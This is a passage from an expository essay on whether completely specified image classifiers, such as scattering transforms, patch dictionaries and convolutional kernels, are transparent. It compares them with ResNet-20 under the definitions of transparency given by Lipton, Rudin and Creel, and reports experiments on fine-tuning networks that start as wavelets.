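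Even then, a score can be split exactly in more than one way. Split by features instead of training images, the −0.2 is the sum of 0.4 from the mean brightness and −0.6 from the difference between the pixels. The contributions of training images also depend on how the kernel measures similarity. In Xue and Roshan's random features, most of the closest matches to a bird weren't birds, so an image that contributes a lot may show a different kind of object.

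A convolutional kernel also lets us see which parts of two images account for their similarity. The final pooling step is a weighted sum over pairs of positions, so each training image's contribution splits into one term per pair. Global pooling on CIFAR-10 gives about a million terms for each of the 50,000 training images. Each term compares two small patches in a single-layer kernel, but in a deep kernel it depends on larger regions around the two positions, so it doesn't identify a single pair of matching details.

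## Does complete specification make a classifier transparent?

Scattering, patch and kernel classifiers are all completely specified, meaning that a known formula gives every step from the pixels to the class score. Whether this makes them transparent depends on the definition, because researchers use the word for several properties, and a classifier can have one of them without the others.

### Senses of transparency

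Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three forms of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns how the model learns, and a model has it if, for example, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution.

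"Reasonable time" is subjective, but Lipton argues that human capacity is so limited that people can only disagree about it by a few orders of magnitude. He also notes that a model's size can differ greatly from the amount of computation needed for one prediction. A balanced decision tree with a million leaves is far too large to read, but it makes each prediction after about 20 tests.

Later papers often apply "algorithmic transparency" to prediction instead of training. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) counts a nearest-neighbour classifier as algorithmically transparent because its procedure is clear. The classifier finds the most similar known example and copies its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also requires only that the mathematical process from input to output be open to scrutiny. Used this way, the term means almost the same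 as complete specification.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. A person can work through a rule such as "0.7 times feature A minus 0.2 times feature B" in seconds, but can't explain its parts without knowing what A and B measure.

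Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers interpretability from the point of view of the people who have to use a model, such as judges deciding on bail. She says an interpretable model usually has a constrained form that makes it useful to someone or that obeys structural knowledge of the domain, such as the constraint that the output can only increase as a certain input increases. She adds that people can handle roughly five to nine things at once. Her example is a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, that predicts reoffending as accurately as a commercial system with more than 130 factors. She calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret.

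In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel (2020) distinguishes three things scientists may need to know about their programs. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used. Each can exist without the others. For instance, when cosmic rays corrupt the data of a telescope on a balloon, scientists can't find the error by examining the algorithm or the code.

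Creel also objects to Lipton's account of simulatability, arguing that following one path from input to output isn't enough because that path may be unusually easy to follow. For example, a faulty input may immediately produce an error message.

Some of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity that Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. Transparency can be a property of a system, or it can describe what a person can know about it. Complete specification is a property of the system, while simulatability and Rudin's criterion depend on the person.

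### Is a trained network any less specified?

The argument for calling scattering transparent starts with the short definition of its feature map. For CIFAR-10, a program can compute the features from the formulas for the wavelet and the averaging window, a few constants for frequency and width, and the choice of three scales, eight angles and two layers. ResNet-20, by comparison, has about 270,000 fitted parameters.

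Each of the 10,416 scattering features is also identified by a colour channel, a position and at most two wavelets with known scales and directions. One feature might measure how much the strength of fine vertical stripes varies from top to bottom in the upper left of the green channel. Theorems limit how much the features can change when the image shifts, stretches or becomes noisy. Fichera and colleagues call their scattering baseline interpretable for reasons like these.

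However, Zhang and colleagues point out that the forward computation of a trained network also has a complete mathematical specification. Anyone with the weights can compute every intermediate value in ResNet-20. Creel agrees that someone could trace each neuron's response in a small network, but argues that they still wouldn't know why the network got an image right or how much each neuron contributed. The learning algorithm is known, but the rule it learned remains opaque. Complete specification therefore can't be what makes scattering more transparent than a trained network.

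Scattering and random filters have equally short specifications. A few lines of code and a random seed can reproduce all of Xue and Roshan's 100,000 filters of 5×5 pixels, which contain at least 2.5 million weights. But no single filter responds to anything that one could name in advance. Scattering has a better claim to transparency because the address of each feature describes what the feature measures.

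### Learned weights on known features

The formulas for the scattering features don't explain the weights of a linear classifier trained on them. The classifier has 10,416 weights and one constant for each of the ten classes. That makes 104,170 fitted numbers, almost 40% as many as in ResNet-20.

The weights do have one clear advantage, which is that the fitting problem has exactly one solution when it includes a penalty on large weights. If training runs to the end, the result depends on the training images, their labels and the strength of the penalty, but not on the random starting point or the order of the images. ResNet-20 lacks this property, which Lipton calls algorithmic transparency.

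A unique weight can still be misleading. Lipton's example is a model of flu risk, in which the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The same can happen with wavelets at neighbouring angles, which respond to many of the same edges. Suppose two such features have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with the label "cat". If all variables have variance 1, the least-squares weights satisfy

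$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}w=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.3\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=(1.21,\,-0.79).$$

The second feature tends to be larger for cats, yet it lowers the cat score. If it were the only feature, its weight would be +0.3. Adding a penalty of 1 to both diagonal entries changes the weights to 0.23 and 0.05, so the sign of the second weight depends on the penalty. Someone reading the weights one by one could easily mistake the second feature for evidence against a cat.

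Reading the weights in groups may help. Because the score is a sum, it splits exactly into seven subtotals: one for the averaged image (48 features), one for each of the three first-order scales (384 features each) and one for each of the three pairs of scales (3,072 features each), for a total of 10,416 features. Seven subtotals are within the limit that Rudin mentions, and a trained network has no such ready-made groups.

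The subtotals are exact, but each one can hide large contributions that cancel. It is also unclear what someone learns from knowing that one pair of scales added 0.4 to the cat score. Splitting the score by position instead gives a 4×4 map of where the evidence lies. Rudin criticises similar maps for trained networks because they leave out how the model uses the information in each region. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. A map of scattering contributions would be an exact part of the calculation, but it would also leave out how the model uses each region.

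### Engineered features and raw pixels

Lipton questions the common belief that linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. A linear model loses simulatability when it has very many features, and decomposability when the features are heavily engineered. Scattering features are both numerous and engineered. Neural networks usually receive raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least have an intuitive meaning.

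This argument is stronger for medical records than for photographs. A patient's age means something by itself, but the brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether a picture shows a cat. Rudin makes the related point that sparsity, or using only a few inputs, makes no sense for pixels. Raw inputs therefore give a trained image classifier little of the advantage that Lipton describes.

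Scattering features are easier to describe than the hidden channels of a trained network, but this is mainly true of the first order. The averaged image and the first-order coefficients account for 1,200 of the 10,416 features. The other 9,216, or 88%, are second-order coefficients, which researchers have found hard to describe even though they know the formula. Leaving them out would lower the accuracy of Oyallon and Mallat's Gaussian SVM by almost eight points.

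Lipton is right that a compact network can be easier to read than a large linear model. A network with ten hidden neurons on CIFAR-10 pixels has 30,840 fitted numbers, less than a third as many as the scattering classifier, and one could display each hidden neuron's weights as a colour picture. But it would probably be much less accurate. ResNet-20 is accurate and has a small number of weights, but that doesn't make it easy to follow, because it needs about 41 million multiplications for one image.

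### One photograph through three classifiers

Suppose someone wants to check by hand why a classifier labelled a CIFAR-10 photograph "cat".

With scattering, the cat score is a sum of 10,416 products and a constant. At one multiplication per second, that takes just under three hours, and the scores for all ten classes take 29 hours. A person could do this by hand, but would still have to rely on a computer for the features. At full resolution, the first layer alone has 24×3×1,024 = 73,728 wavelet outputs, each a weighted sum over many pixels.

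(This count is for a linear classifier directly on the transform. Zarka and colleagues' version mixes the channels first, so its final features no longer have a single scale and direction.)

The classifier with 60,000 patches takes far longer to check. At each of 729 positions, it marks the 24,000 closest dictionary entries, so checking even one position means following 24,000 responses. After averaging, the cat score is a weighted sum of 7.68 million features, which would take 89 days to compute at one multiplication per second. A smaller dictionary shortens the sum but reduces accuracy.

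A kernel classifier trained on all of CIFAR-10 adds up 50,000 weighted similarities, one for each training image. A person doing the multiplications for the cat score at one per second would need about 14 hours, and each similarity is itself a long calculation. With the pooled convolutional tangent kernel, comparing one new photograph with all the training images requires about 52 billion table entries per layer. The most accurate fixed-kernel classifier used a million training images, so its sum has a million terms.

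Following only the largest terms may not be enough. Suppose that the 50,000 contributions all have the same size $c$ and random signs. Their sum is then typically around $\sqrt{50{,}000}\,c\approx224c$, while any 100 of them add up to at most $100c$. Real contributions differ in size, so a short list may do better, but one would have to compute the whole sum to find out.

None of the three classifiers is simulatable in the strict sense of a person holding the whole model in mind at once. Scattering comes closest, but its sum has more than 9,000 terms, and people can handle nine things at most.

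Creel's objection about easy paths matters less here than for ordinary programs. The classifier applies the same feature formulas and weights to all photographs, so they all go through the same steps. Still, a person who checked the calculation for one cat photograph by hand would learn little about which other images the classifier would call cats.

Knowing the formulas doesn't answer Creel's other two questions either. Standard software computes scattering with filters in the Fourier domain, whereas Zhang and colleagues use small filters on the pixels and halve the image after each step. Someone who knows only the formula doesn't know which program ran or how it handled the edges of the image. Run transparency is a particular problem for the largest kernels, because reproducing a score exactly requires the randomly altered training images and the point at which the iterative solver stopped,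 as well as the kernel formula.

| Sense | Scattering, linear classifier | Patches, linear classifier | Fixed convolutional kernel | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | Yes | Yes, with the stored patches | Yes, with the training images | Yes, with the weights |
| Simulatability | No | No | No | No |
| Decomposability | Partly: first-order features have short descriptions | Partly: each filter is a visible picture | Partly: each term belongs to one training image | Hardly, beyond the pixels |
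| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | Yes, with a penalty on the weights | Yes, but not for the two-convolution version | Yes | No |
| Constrained form (Rudin) | Partly: additive and stable, but too many terms | Partly: additive, but too many terms | Partly: compares cases, but too many of them | Hardly |
| Functional transparency (Creel) | For the features, not for what makes a cat | For the features, not for what makes a cat | For the similarity, not for what makes a cat | For the learning algorithm only |

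(The two-convolution version of the patch classifier fails on algorithmic transparency because its training problem is non-convex.)

The verdicts under Rudin's criterion are the most debatable. She gives additivity as an example of a useful constraint, and the stability of scattering reflects knowledge about images. She also describes a range from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, and a scattering classifier fits somewhere on it. But with 9,216 second-order coefficients and their weights, it comes close to her definition of a black box as a function too complicated to comprehend.

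Rudin's example from computer vision is a trained network by Chen, Li and colleagues. It compares parts of a bird photograph with learned prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and classifies the bird by a weighted sum of the similarities. A kernel classifier uses the same kind of sum, but with whole training images in place of chosen parts. A person can inspect and dispute the network's prototypes, even though gradient descent learned the features used to compute the similarities. So an explanation can be useful to people without fixed features. They still have to accept the learned measure of similarity, which may not match what people think looks alike.

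### Training that stays close to a known algorithm

Zhang and colleagues look for a middle way between fixed features and ordinary training, in which a network starts out as a known algorithm and then learns. They call an interpretation generic if it applies to every network of a certain design, whatever its weights. For example, a sparse-coding network still computes sparse codes after training has changed its dictionary, but this doesn't explain what the new dictionary contains. A specific interpretation relates the network's actual weights to known operations.

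They start with the scattering transform because it has a clear purpose for textures. They treat a photograph of gravel, for example, as one sample from a random process, and a class as a set of such processes. If the process is stationary and ergodic, averages over one large enough image approximate the expected values of the process. Scattering coefficients are such averages, so the untrained network estimates statistics that should differ between classes if the model fits the images.

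The network has four to six blocks with 5×5 filters at four angles. The weights that connect different channels start at zero, as the plain transform requires. Zhang and colleagues first fit the linear classifier, then train all the weights together with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the filters' distance from their starting values. With $\lambda=0$, only the small learning rate keeps the filters near the wavelets.

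They tested this on four datasets. DTD contains textures, EuroSAT satellite images of land use, MINC-2500 materials in everyday scenes, and SuroTex a large collection of textures. The comparison includes the same network with random starting filters and Zarka and colleagues' design with learned channel mixing. The smallest training sets have about six images per class for DTD, eight or nine for EuroSAT, four for MINC-2500 and one for SuroTex. These are the average test accuracies:

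| Dataset | Training set | Fixed scattering | Fine-tuned, $\lambda=0$ | Fine-tuned, $\lambda=1$ | Random start | Learned mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | Smallest | 17.2% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 11.1% | 6.9% |
| DTD | Full | 35.4% | 43.3% | 40.8% | 34.1% | 21.9% |
| EuroSAT | Smallest | 27.8% | 64.8% | 62.8% | 45.4% | 43.9% |
| EuroSAT | Full | 87.1% | 94.5% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| MINC-2500 | Smallest | 9.0% | 15.6% | 15.5% | 11.9% | 15.0% |
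| MINC-2500 | Full | 40.6% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 55.4% | 69.6% |
| SuroTex | Smallest | 34.7% | 60.1% | 58.9% | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| SuroTex | Full | 94.6% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

Starting from wavelets helps most when there are few training images. On EuroSAT, the fine-tuned network beats the random start by 19 points with the smallest training set and by 2.5 points with the full one. Its lead over learned mixing on the smallest MINC-2500 set is only 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. Completely fixed features do worse than the random start on the smallest training set of every dataset except DTD.

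Staying closer to the original algorithm lowers accuracy on the full training sets. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 reduces it by 1.2 points on SuroTex, about 2.5 on DTD and EuroSAT, and 7.2 on MINC-2500. Zhang and colleagues describe MINC-2500 as the least texture-like of the four, so the original algorithm fits it least well. Learned mixing beats the best fine-tuned network by 12 points on MINC-2500 but does very badly on DTD, where it has 26.8 million parameters and few training images.

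The penalty has to pull the network towards a sensible target. When Zhang and colleagues pulled the randomly started network towards zero with $\lambda=1$, its accuracy on the full DTD set was 2.5%, close to the 2.1% expected from guessing. Pulling the same network towards the wavelets avoided this collapse.

Three measurements bear on whether the trained filters are still wavelets. A wavelet's weights must add up to zero, so Zhang and colleagues measured how far each filter's sum is from zero. The randomly started filters clearly fail this test. The typical fine-tuned filter comes much closer to zero, although the worst one gets further away as the training set grows. A filter could pass without being a wavelet, so the comparison with the best-fitting Morlet wavelets is stronger evidence. That match was closer for filters that had moved less from their starting values.

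They then compared the direction, frequency and width of each fitted wavelet with those of the original wavelet. These had hardly changed on any dataset with $\lambda=1$, but they changed considerably on DTD, MINC-2500 and SuroTex with $\lambda=0$. The filters of the most accurate fine-tuned networks are therefore the ones that least resemble those the original algorithm produced.

These measurements support a specific interpretation of the filters but reveal less about the whole network. Training can also connect channels that the scattering transform keeps apart. A feature that combines several channels may no longer have one scale and direction, even if every filter leading to it still looks like a wavelet. Zhang and colleagues don't measure this mixing or explain the final classifier's weights. They also ran no experiments on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so it is unclear how far a network for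 photographs of objects would have to move from its starting point.

### Testing whether people understand the model

Zhang and colleagues compare filters with wavelets, but they don't test whether a person can use the result to predict or explain a classification. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) shows how one might do this for simpler models. In its survey, people chose the correct output of a formula from several options to measure simulatability. To measure decomposability, they answered questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval. There is no standard protocol for either measurement.

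The simulatability test would be hopeless for a sum of 10,416 terms, but a version of the decomposability test could work for scattering. Researchers could show people a striped patch and ask which first-order features grow when the stripes turn by 45 degrees. A harder question would be whether the seven subtotals help people predict which photographs the classifier gets wrong. Guessing the answers from the form of the model would be risky because, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), extensive experiments with people on interpretable models and on explanations of black boxes have produced some nonintuitive results.
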